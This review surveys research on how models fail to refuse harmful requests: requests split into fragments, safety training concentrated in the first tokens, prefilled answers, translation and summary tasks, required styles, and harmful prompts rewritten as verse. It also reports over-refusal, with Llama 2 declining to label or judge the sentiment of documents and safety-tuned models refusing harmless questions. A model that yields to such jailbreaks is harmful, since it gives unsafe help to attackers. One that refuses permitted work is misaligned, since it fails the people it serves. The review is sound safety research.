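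It looks unlikely that the models gave unsafe answers because they could not put the fragments together. A model that fails to work out the aim cannot fulfil it, so this failure would make the models look safer. Fu and colleagues also tested this directly with harmless requests on related subjects, divided in the same ways. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of the aims from fragments. With four fragments in the longest text, it reconstructed every harmless aim, but 60% of its answers to the harmful versions were unsafe. The published accuracies are all multiples of five, which suggests a small test set, and success with harmless aims does not prove that the model handled the harmful ones in the same way.

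The comparison with the fully stated requests may exaggerate the gap between the rows. AdvBench dates from 2023 and many researchers use it, so developers may have trained their models on those requests or similar ones. If so, the models' perfect refusal rate would overstate how well they judge plainly stated harm in general. The researchers found the same pattern with requests from HarmBench, but that is also a well-known benchmark. The gap is so large that familiarity seems unlikely to account for all of it.

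More reasoning lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Fu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Averaged over the three kinds of division, the ASR with no added text was 28% at low effort, 9% at medium and 8% at high. With the longest added text, it was 88%, 60% and 37%.

The researchers also read the smaller gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning to classify its failures, using 900 answers across the three levels. In many unsafe answers, the model combined the fragments without identifying the result as harmful. In others, it gave a warning and then complied. The figures are percentages of all answers with 16,000 tokens of added text.

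| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Medium | 60 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
| High | 76 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

Between low and high effort, cases of unidentified harm fell by about four fifths, while cases with a warning fell by half. This is roughly what the form-over-meaning hypothesis predicts for a model that first works out what the text means. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of its processing, and more effort may also change how readily it applies its rules. The fragments also impose no rule of form, though they resemble the acrostic puzzle in that the model has to construct the request before it can judge it.

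Safety training that works on plain requests did not fully carry over to divided ones. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. SafePath trains a model to open its reasoning with a short sentence about safety, and STAR-1 trains it on a small set of safety examples. Neither version gave an unsafe answer when the request appeared in full. When the request was divided, 18% of the SafePath version's answers and 45% of the STAR-1 version's were unsafe. The original model's rates were 28% for full requests and 66% for divided ones.

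The ranking of the two methods depends on the kind of request. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods on plain harmful requests to the same model, and there STAR-1 did better, with 0.2% unsafe answers against 6.4% for SafePath. Considering safety at the start of reasoning may be more useful when the harm is not yet visible, or it may just make the model more cautious. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the SafePath version refused 41.2% of XSTest's harmless questions and the STAR-1 version 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

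### Why an answer that has begun tends to continue

Models are very good at completion tasks, such as finishing "The best thing about a rainy Sunday is", because they do the same task in pretraining. A refusal would interrupt the sentence, and the model has to decide how to continue before it has written the part that a reader would judge.

The usual explanation of how this affects safety comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. If the model gets past those tokens without refusing, it continues much as it would have without safety training.

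To show this, they compared safety-trained versions of two models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the base versions that had only been through pretraining. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer that another model had written. At every position in those answers, they computed how differently the two versions predicted the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given position is

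KL = sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the token's probability in the safety-trained model and q its probability in the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose the first token can only be "Sorry" or "Sure". If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). Further into the answer, the safety-trained model might give the next word a probability of 0.9 and the base model might give the same word 0.85, with the remainder on one alternative. The divergence there is about 0.01. In both pairs of models, Qi and colleagues found much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later on.

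They also looked at how refusals begin. The safety-trained Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When the researchers started the answers of the base models, which had no safety training, with phrases like these, the models mostly went on to refuse. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama base model, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma base model. A base model can evidently continue a refusal once it has been started, so safety training can achieve a great deal by teaching the model only how to start one.

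Training might change only the opening of an answer because that is enough to make a harmful answer unlikely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If these are 0.7 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.63. Cutting the probability of the opening to 0.001 reduces the total to 0.0009, even though the probability of the rest is still 0.9. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training does little to change that second probability. People who write example answers do not naturally begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In training that rewards the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for what would follow one.

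The weakness shows up in practice. Qi and colleagues found that models give unsafe answers far more often when someone else supplies the opening of the answer, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found the same in tests of 32 open models. These findings apply to completion tasks only by analogy, because the supplied words in those experiments were part of the model's own answer. In an ordinary completion task, the unfinished sentence is part of the user's message, and the model still chooses the first token of its answer. In both cases, though, the natural next token continues a text rather than starting a refusal.

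The acrostic case may involve the same weakness. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually begins its refusals with "I", but the puzzle required it to begin with the solution. If Claude's safety training was also concentrated in the first tokens, the model would have passed the point where it was most likely to refuse by the time it solved the puzzle, and the start of the next sentence would have been another chance to refuse. Qi and colleagues did not test Claude in this way, so the connection is only plausible.

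### What later work has added

The concentration in early tokens has two proposed causes. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute it to models' tendency to continue consistently with whatever they have begun. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for ordinary language because several wordings usually fit.

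A model learns little from a token it already expects. In the most common form of training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, and one at 0.95 gets 0.05. If the base model already expects the rest of a refusal once it has seen "I cannot", it learns nearly everything from those two words.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the idealised case in which later tokens are almost certain. If every later token has a probability above 1 − ε, the effect of training on the predictions at those tokens is at most a constant times √(2ε). When ε is 0.05, this limit is about a third of the constant. When ε is 0.5, which is closer to what they measured, the limit is the full constant and restricts little. They acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption.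 The theory therefore explains why training should affect early tokens more, but not why later ones should barely change.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers an explanation based on token position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many parts of the answer. The signal for later tokens passes through longer, more complicated dependencies and becomes diluted. If this explanation is right, the imbalance would arise in any training on whole answers, regardless of how predictable their endings are. Lyu and colleagues' explanation implies that the imbalance should shrink if the later parts of the example answers were harder to predict. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how formulaic the refusals are.

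Lyu and colleagues also dispute that the number of protected tokens is the right thing to measure. A model can drift into harmful text at any point in an answer, and it then tends to continue in order to stay consistent with what it has written. They argue that it needs to be able to break off wherever that happens. Qi and colleagues had already moved toward this by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

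A model can still represent an answer as harmful after it has started writing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers and recorded the model's internal activity at that point. Using this activity, a simple linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several developers. Activity at the last ordinary token of the answer was consistently less informative. The signal at the marker became clearer as the answer grew longer, presumably because there was more harmful text to detect.

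The marker could also change the model's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write a short continuation after it, most of the well-aligned models refused in more than 95% of cases, even hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. They suggest this happens because so many refusals in training come directly after the marker. Qi and colleagues' finding therefore holds for what models do, but much of the information about harm is still there after the first few tokens. The model fails to act on it while continuing the text. A later refusal does not undo what the model has already written, so an early judgment is still useful.

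Reasoning models have an additional opening, the start of their written reasoning. Yang and colleagues compared three small reasoning models, made by training existing models on DeepSeek-R1's output, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They measured activity along internal directions associated with refusal. This activity was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they processed harmful requests. At the first token they wrote, it stayed strong in the ordinary models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models' answers began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they ended in a refusal.

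When Yang and colleagues made the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", the ASR on plain harmful requests fell from 49% to 20% in the Qwen-based model and from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based one. Longer openings of up to eight tokens were not reliably better. The researchers then trained an artificial first token without changing the rest of the model, and this reduced the ASR to 4.8% and 2.2% respectively. A token trained in the same way but placed at the beginning of the user's prompt did not reduce it at all, so the timing of the intervention evidently matters a great deal, at least in these models. The intervention also raised the share of XSTest questions that the models handled wrongly, by refusing harmless ones or answering harmful ones, from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen-based model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama-based one.

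Developers may be able to train a model to settle whether to comply at a later and better point than its first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The researchers compared it with a version without the safety training, using the same kind of token-by-token measurement as Qi and colleagues. The difference between the two was spread across the written assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the decision and faded once the reply began. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The reply thus still depended heavily on how the model's output began, but that output now began with an assessment of the request.

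## Translating, summarising and correcting text the user supplies

When a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, the model can read the whole letter before it writes anything. It doesn't have to assemble a word from initials or piece together an aim from fragments. If it then helps with something harmful, the reason can't be that it discovered the meaning too late.

When a user asks a model to translate, summarise or correct a text, the content already exists, so the model has to judge what its change would add. Suppose a note reads "If your dog barks again, you will be sorry." Translating it for the person who received it helps them understand a threat, while translating it for the sender helps deliver one. The instruction and the translation could be identical in both cases, so the model needs more than these to decide whether to help.

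### The same documents under eight instructions

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, first measured how refusal varies between such tasks. (NLP, or natural language processing, is computer work on text.) They collected 6,985 harmful documents by getting past two models' safeguards and recording their answers to requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They then gave the documents to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under eight prompts. Seven prompts set an ordinary task, and the eighth was blank, so the model received only the document. They counted a document as processed if the model's answer did not begin with a stock refusal phrase.

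The documents came from only about 500 requests, so many were on similar topics. To keep a few topics from dominating the results, the researchers grouped the documents into 1,000 clusters of similar texts and took one from each. They also used an automatic toxicity score to select the 1,000 most toxic and 1,000 least toxic documents. The table gives the percentage of documents that Llama 2 7B processed.

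| Task | Varied topics | Most toxic | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 31.6 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Restore capital letters | 24.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Judge the sentiment | 19.2 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| No instruction | 17.2 | 7.2 | 24.1 |
| Classify the topic | 17.0 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| Predict the next sentence | 11.3 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
| Answer a question about the text | 10.2 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| Translate into Chinese | 10.1 | 2.3 | 19.0 |

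The model refused summaries least often and translations most often in all three groups. Judging from the published figures, it summarised about 26% of documents across the whole collection and translated about 8%. It also translated the fewest (7.7%) of 1,000 long, unsafe answers from another dataset, BeaverTails, but it summarised about as many (34.4%) as it judged for sentiment (34.9%).

Google's Gemini Pro showed the same gap as Llama 2 on 100 of the documents, processing 28 when asked for a summary and 4 when asked for a translation, so the gap is probably not just a result of Llama 2 having learned mostly from English text. Even if no document was in both groups, chance would produce a split as uneven as 28 to 4 only about once in 50,000 trials. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their search for refusal phrases is crude, but it would probably have missed refusals written in Chinese,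 which would make the gap look smaller. They also left out several models, including Vicuna 7B and Falcon 7B, because those models processed nearly everything. The results therefore describe models with enough safety training to refuse some of these tasks.

The blank prompt, which supplies a document without an instruction, is the study's closest equivalent to a control. On the varied topics, adding an instruction to summarise nearly doubled the share of documents the model processed, while an instruction to translate cut it by about two fifths. The comparison is imperfect because a document alone isn't a request, and it is unclear what counts as "processing" one. Still, adding an ordinary instruction evidently does not always make the model more compliant.

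The pattern of refusals across tasks also fits poorly with the form-over-meaning hypothesis. If working on form distracted the model from meaning, it should have refused least often on the tasks that need the least understanding. But it refused to restore capital letters, which takes hardly any understanding, more often than it refused to summarise, which takes a great deal.

The model still reacted to content, processing fewer of the toxic documents under every instruction. The drop from the least toxic group to the most toxic was about 55% for summaries and 88% for translations, so the instruction to summarise seems to have weakened the reaction without removing it. The cause of the reaction is less certain, because the toxicity score mainly measures offensive language, and calmly written dangerous instructions could score low. The model may have been responding to alarming vocabulary,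 as it often does in requests with no document attached.

### Why summaries and translations might differ

Fu and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Instruction tuning includes many summaries, translations and classifications, so models learn to be useful at these tasks, while safety training consists mostly of questions without an accompanying document. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation.

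The explanation accounts for why models process harmful documents at all, but not for the gap between the tasks, since the researchers list translation as a standard part of instruction tuning too. Translation requires writing out every harmful sentence, whereas a summary can stay general, but this difference may not explain the gap either. Restoring capital letters also requires writing out every sentence, and the model did that more than twice as often as it translated the varied documents. The researchers describe their account as speculation and say they had no direct way to measure the balance between usefulness and safety.

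Fu and colleagues also draw indirect evidence from document length. Safety training tends to use short texts, so models should have seen fewer examples of refusing long ones. The researchers tested the 1,000 longest harmful answers in BeaverTails, the 1,000 shortest and a random 1,000. In most tasks, the models processed the longest documents most often. The exceptions were restoring capital letters and predicting the next sentence, two tasks the researchers think may be rare in instruction tuning. The result fits their explanation, but long answers may also differ from short ones in subject and tone.

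They also found that carrying out one task on a harmful document often made a model less likely to refuse the next.

### Long documents and openly harmful instructions

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, varied length more carefully. It tested 16 models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 1,543 cases averaging 5,424 words. Annotators found web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote three instructions for each, and the team kept the one most likely to draw an unsafe answer.

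Fu and colleagues attached innocent instructions to harmful documents, whereas the instructions in LongSafety are for something harmful and the document may be quite ordinary. One example is a request to rewrite a patient's symptoms, for personal gain, so that a mild fever sounds serious. Here the change itself plainly does the harm, and a good model should decline to make it.

The table gives the average percentage of cases in which models behaved safely. When there was a document, Lu and colleagues tried the instruction both before and after the text and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, there was only one answer. The stricter rule lowers the score even if the document has no effect. If each answer has an 80% chance of being safe and the two are independent, both are safe only 64% of the time. The last column applies this calculation to each task.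 Answers to such similar prompts usually agree, so the rule's real effect is probably smaller.

| Task | Instruction alone | With the document | Expected from two independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 83.9 | 47.8 | 70.4 |
| Answering questions | 79.9 | 46.3 | 63.8 |
| Brainstorming | 67.8 | 29.8 | 46.0 |
| Writing new text | 58.4 | 28.3 | 34.1 |
| Summarising | 54.8 | 25.3 | 30.0 |
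| Rewriting | 62.9 | 23.6 | 39.6 |

Safety fell in every task when the model had a document to work from. The scoring rule cannot explain the whole fall for most tasks, but it could explain a large part of it for summaries. Summarising was also the least safe task without a document, so the summarising instructions may have been harder to recognise as harmful. Each task had its own documents and instructions, so comparisons between tasks are less reliable than in Fu and colleagues' study, which used the same documents for every task. Both studies still found models more willing to summarise than to answer questions.

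Lu and colleagues then tried to identify what mattered about the documents. They gave four models 400 of the instructions with no document, random words, an unrelated document, or the original document. The last three were the same length, so the scoring rule does not distort the comparison between them. All four models were least safe with the original document. The differences were fairly small for the two Llama 3.1 models and larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

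In a second experiment, they cut 200 long documents into 100-word paragraphs, ranked these by relevance to the harmful subject, and built shorter versions from the most relevant. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The paragraphs added last were the least relevant, so length itself seems to have been the problem, much as Fu and colleagues proposed. The GPT models became much less safe over the first 500 words and then hardly changed. That first page of relevant material may have supplied the substance for a harmful answer or made the request look like a routine reading task, but the experiment can't show which.

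Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely in 77.7% of cases with a document, GPT-4o in 40.4% and Llama 3.1 8B in 13.4%, though Llama's rate was 74.2% with the instructions alone. Prompts that reminded models to put safety first raised the rates of all four models tested, but a large gap remained between the rates with and without a document. Developers have replaced all of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current ones fail.

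### When compliance is the right answer

Both studies treat refusal as the safe outcome. This is reasonable for the instruction about the fever, but often not for a harmless instruction applied to a harmful document, because many people have to work with such documents. A moderator needs to know whether a post in a language they can't read contains a threat. A journalist may want a summary of an extremist group's manifesto, and a researcher may need thousands of abusive messages sorted by topic. A court translator has to translate a threat exactly, since softening it would change the evidence. Refusing in these cases doesn't remove the harmful text, and it makes the text harder for people to deal with.

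The change can also do harm of its own. It adds capability when it lets someone do something they couldn't do with the original. Repairing a faulty procedure can do this, as can translating technical instructions into the only language a reader knows. The change adds reach when the result will affect more people or persuade them better, as when a model polishes propaganda or translates it for a new audience. Labelling a text by topic adds practically no capability or reach. A summary usually removes detail, but one that gathers scattered steps from a long document into a short list may be more useful to a wrongdoer than the original.

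Fu and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness of a model's output did not strongly predict refusal. They had expected models to refuse most where the output was most harmful, and they scored each output with a moderation model. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capitals scored highest because they keep much of the source, while judgments of sentiment scored low. Only translation fit the expectation. Summarising and restoring capitals were among the tasks the models were most willing to do.

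But the harmfulness of the output is the wrong standard for these tasks, because the user already had most of the harmful material. Judged by what the change adds, a greater willingness to summarise than to translate is defensible, but refusing to label documents is not. Llama 2 7B refused to classify the topic of 83% of the varied documents and 93% of the most toxic ones, and refused to judge the sentiment of 81% and 90% respectively. These are a moderator's tasks, and the answer is a word or two that could hardly help anyone do harm. A good deal of what looks like strong safety in the study is therefore over-refusal. The model also refused to restore capital letters in about three quarters of the varied documents, which suggests that its refusals did not depend on what the change would add.

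Graders can make the same mistake. Lu and colleagues point out that an answer may repeat attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them, and that a grader that hasn't seen the document may mark the answer as unsafe. Their grader summarises the document first. On 500 test cases, it was 92.0% accurate with the summary and 89.6% accurate without it.

### What developers tell their models to do

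OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule titled "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". The October 2025 version prohibits sexual content involving minors in every circumstance, including when the model is transforming text the user supplies. It also restricts a wider class of content, including sensitive personal data and detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. The model must not generate this restricted content, even for informational or historical purposes, except in specific cases where it is transforming what the user has supplied.

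The document also states that disallowed content still counts as disallowed when it is disguised, such as by being written backwards or in another language. Together, these rules make it important who supplied the material. A model that composes dangerous instructions in Spanish breaks the rules just as it would in English, but one that translates instructions the user has pasted in may fall under the exception.

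Two other principles apply to these tasks. Instructions inside quoted text or a data file have no authority by default, so if the note about the dog ended with "answer in rhyme", the model should translate those words and not obey them. If a request is ambiguous, the model should assume the best reasonable interpretation. OpenAI accepts that this will sometimes help someone with bad intentions. In its example, the model tells a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could ask the same question. The company regards the thief's request as misuse by a person and deals with it under its usage policies.

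On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The rule on transformations has probably survived in substance, though this is an inference. Working from a comparison of the old and new texts, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the red lines were unchanged, the order of authority was fundamentally unchanged, and the whole was similar in philosophy and practice. None of the changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* name for an earlier update, in August 2026, touched the rule. However, general continuity does not establish that this exception kept its wording or scope.

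The new values would support much the same approach. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Accounting for consequences is a reason to consider what a change adds, and following professional norms is a reason to translate accurately, even when the original is unpleasant.

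Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October update may have widened the contrast. For transformation tasks, a rule with a stated exception is easier to test, but it may fit badly when the supplied text is harmless and the requested change is harmful. An appeal to character leaves more room to consider who is asking and why, but makes it harder to predict what the model will do with a given document.

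A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, also reports significant gaps. Its example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree) despite OpenAI's rules.

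### Two cases

Suppose the dog's owner pastes in the note, which is in Portuguese, and asks for an English translation to show the police. The note contains no prohibited material or dangerous instructions, and the user supplied it. Translating it gives the sender no new way to carry out the threat, and it lets the owner and the police understand the note clearly. The model should translate the note and keep the threat. A translation such as "Please keep your dog quiet" might look safer to an automatic grader, but it would mislead the police.

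In a harder case, a user asks the model to correct a page of notes on opening a bicycle lock without the key. The notes are full of spelling mistakes and missing a step. The user could be an owner who has lost the key or a thief, so the purpose is unclear. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should assume the better interpretation, and correcting the spelling gives the user no new information.

If the model supplies the missing step, the information comes from the model, so the exception for supplied text no longer clearly applies, and the model should judge the step as if the user had asked for it outright. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the 2025 Spec allows neutral facts but not detailed instructions that could increase the risk. The cautious answer is to correct the language and leave the gap. Because so little is at stake here, a model that assumed the user was a locked-out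 owner and filled the gap would not be making a serious mistake, but filling a similar gap in notes on a dangerous weapon would be one.

The form-over-meaning hypothesis predicts that a model correcting a procedure line by line may treat a missing step as one more error, and so could move from editing to giving advice without distinguishing between the two. Neither study tests this, since restoring capital letters leaves the content unchanged and an instruction like the one about the fever states its harmful purpose openly. A suitable experiment would give models two versions of the same text, one with only spelling mistakes and one with a missing step, and ask them only to correct it.

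## How lists and verse affect refusal

A request for a poem, such as "Write a four-line poem about why bread rises", is a constrained writing task because it sets a rule for the answer. A request can also be written in verse without setting such a rule. Someone who writes "My loaf sits flat, my oven's hot; what does it need that it has not?" probably wants a plain answer about yeast. Researchers use the word "style" for both kinds of request.

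Whether a style is required of the answer or used in the request matters for working out why a model fails. When a user requires a style for the answer, the rest of the request can stay the same, but the model has to follow a rule while it writes. The form-over-meaning hypothesis applies most directly to this case. When the request itself is in an unusual style, the model can answer in any style, but the request has been reworded. The lines about the loaf, for example, never mention bread or rising. If a harmful request in verse gets an unsafe answer, the cause might be the verse or the missing words.

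### Removing the required style

Xiao and colleagues took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks, each containing a pattern that asked for an answer in a particular style, and tested models on them with and without the pattern. In 32 of the 36 models, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher with the pattern. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0002, so a difference this consistent would be very unlikely if the patterns had no effect. Mistral's models had the largest increases, while Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models had small increases or decreases. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the increase, and two other graders gave much the same results.

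To look for an explanation, the team measured the models' average attention to the words of the style pattern in each request and subtracted their average attention to the harmful content. Models with a larger difference tended to have larger increases in ASR. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.456 across 35 models.

The correlation is moderate, and it may partly reflect other differences between developers, since Mistral's models ranked high on both measures and Gemma's ranked low. It also disappeared in two of the seven benchmarks. One of these was XSTest, whose harmful questions are so blunt that the models refused nearly all of them with or without a style pattern. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether altering a model's attention changed its answers, and they acknowledge that researchers have long disputed how much attention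 explains about a model's behaviour.

Xiao and colleagues also counted how often pairs of adjacent words from the style patterns occurred in the instruction-tuning data for OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish this data. Patterns that had raised the ASR shared more word pairs with the data than patterns in requests that remained unsuccessful. The researchers suspected that a model trained on many harmless requests for lists comes to treat a request for a list as a sign of harmlessness.

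### Whether the shortened requests were still requests

Removing a style pattern can also remove the act of asking, as with "healthy snacks", but this objection applies to only some of the shortened requests. Xiao and colleagues print one example from each benchmark, and in six of the seven the shortened version is a command, much as "How can I bake bread?" would become "Bake bread." Such a change replaces a request for information with an instruction the model can't carry out, and a model might decline for that reason alone. The removed words were also often just the beginning of a question, such as "How can I", rather than a rule of form. The result for 32 of 36 models therefore compares normal wording with clipped wording, and required styles such as lists account for an unknown part of the difference.

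In a smaller but more informative control experiment, Xiao and colleagues chose 50 harmful phrases by hand, added each of six styles to every phrase (such as "create a list to" or "write a poem to"), and tested the same 36 models. The table gives the average rise in ASR over the phrase alone.

| Style required of the answer | Rise in ASR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| List | 1.5 |
| Code | 3.5 |
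| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |

The baseline is still the bare phrase, so the ASR might rise simply because the additions supply a verb and turn the phrase into a request. But all six additions do this, so if it explained the effect, they should all have raised the ASR by similar amounts. Asking for a list raised it by only 1.5 points, or about 27 more unsafe answers among 1,800. Unless a list also makes models more careful and so cancels the effect of asking, asking contributes very little and can't account for the rises with poems, news stories and Shakespearean English.

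The control therefore supports the general claim that a required style can weaken refusal, but not the example the paper uses to introduce it, because asking ordinary models for a list seems to make hardly any difference to refusal.

The larger figures have weaknesses too. The ASR rose in 31 of the 36 models with Shakespearean English but in only 19 with poems and 16 with legal documents, so some of these averages depend on large changes in about half the models. Graders may also misjudge unusual prose, as *Know Thy Judge* found. Xiao and colleagues checked their benchmark results with other graders, but the benchmark's requests seldom call for prose as unusual as Shakespearean English. A cleaner baseline would have been a full request with no special style, such as "Explain why bread rises".

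If working on a rule leaves a model less capacity for judging harm, harder rules should impair that judgment more. The styles with the largest and smallest effects fit this explanation, since Shakespearean English is plausibly the hardest of the six and a list the easiest. However, a news story had the second-largest effect, and it is not obviously harder to write than a poem or a piece of code. A gap in training would also explain the two extremes, because safety training must contain very few refusals of requests for Shakespearean English and many refusals of requests for lists.

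That second explanation is hard to reconcile with the word counts from OLMo's data, which suggested that familiar styles were the risky ones. If so, lists should have been among the riskiest.

### Training on harmless lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues tested the influence of training directly by fine-tuning a model, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, after filtering out any about lists or poems. They then made several versions of this set, including one where every instruction asked for a list, one where every instruction asked for a poem, one with no style patterns, and one that kept the varied patterns of the originals. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the team discarded any with safety-related content. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on these sets and tested every copy on the 2,134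 harmful requests in each style.

All the copies became less safe, which is a common result of fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The ASR rose especially sharply when the test style matched the training style. Copies trained on lists had the largest overall increase, including in other styles, and copies trained on varied patterns had the smallest. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones removed much of the increase. Whether the style pattern came at the beginning or end of a request made little difference.

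When Xiao and colleagues trained the model on "create a list to" and tested it on other ways of asking for a list, the ASR still rose considerably, so the model had learned more than the exact wording. The rise was much smaller when they trained and tested with only "create". Because "create" is also a verb, this second result is a better response to the objection about the missing verb than the six-style control, but it applies only to a model that has had this extra training.

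The researchers repeated the training on three models, with 10,000 examples per style. The table shows the change in attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points, on harmful requests written in the same style as the training examples.

| Training and test style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
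| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

The one decrease offers limited reassurance because Qwen2.5 3B already gave unsafe answers to at least half of the harmful requests for Shakespearean English before training, so it had less room to get worse.

Two further results for the Llama model show that a match in style does not always explain the damage. After training on news stories, its ASR rose by 34 points on requests for news stories but by less than 1 point on the benchmark requests in their original wording. After training on legal documents, its ASR rose by 57 points on requests for legal documents, 52 points on the original requests, and an average of 56 points across all six styles. Training on legal documents had undone most of the model's safety training, whatever the style of the request.

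The list results help to reconcile the two accounts of which styles are risky. Asking an ordinary model for a list barely affects refusal, yet training on 10,000 harmless lists raised the ASR by 27 to 28 points in two of the three models. Writing a list is no harder after the training than before, so the difficulty of the rule can't be the cause. The cause may instead be the balance between harmless examples and refusals within each style. A developer's original training probably includes plenty of both for lists, but the extra training added only harmless ones. Shakespearean English may start out unbalanced because hardly anyone writes refusals for it. This is an inference, since most developers do not publish their training data, but it fits both experiments and Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, which adds a few refusals in the same style as the new examples.

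These experiments favour a gap in training over the form-over-meaning hypothesis, at least for rules as easy as "make it a list".

### Harmful requests in verse

The best-known study of style and refusal put requests into verse but let the models answer in any form. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem. Every model answered both the original and the poem once. Three language models, which in some cases were also among those tested, graded the answers by majority vote.

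The average attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse. The rate was higher for verse in all 12 of the benchmark's harm categories, by 25 to 45 percentage points. The differences between developers were much larger.

| Developer | ASR in prose (%) | ASR in verse (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 57 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3 | 62.2 | 56 |
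| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 49 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 46 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 38 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3 |

Few of the 25 models had an ASR near the 43% average in verse. Twelve were above 55% and seven were below 10%, so the weakness was widespread in late 2025, but some developers had already avoided most of it. The paper's most quoted figure, an ASR up to 18 times higher in verse, comes from Qwen3 Max, whose ASR rose from a very low 2.9% in prose to 55.4% in verse. DeepSeek's chat model had a larger increase in percentage points but a much smaller ratio, because its ASR in prose was higher.

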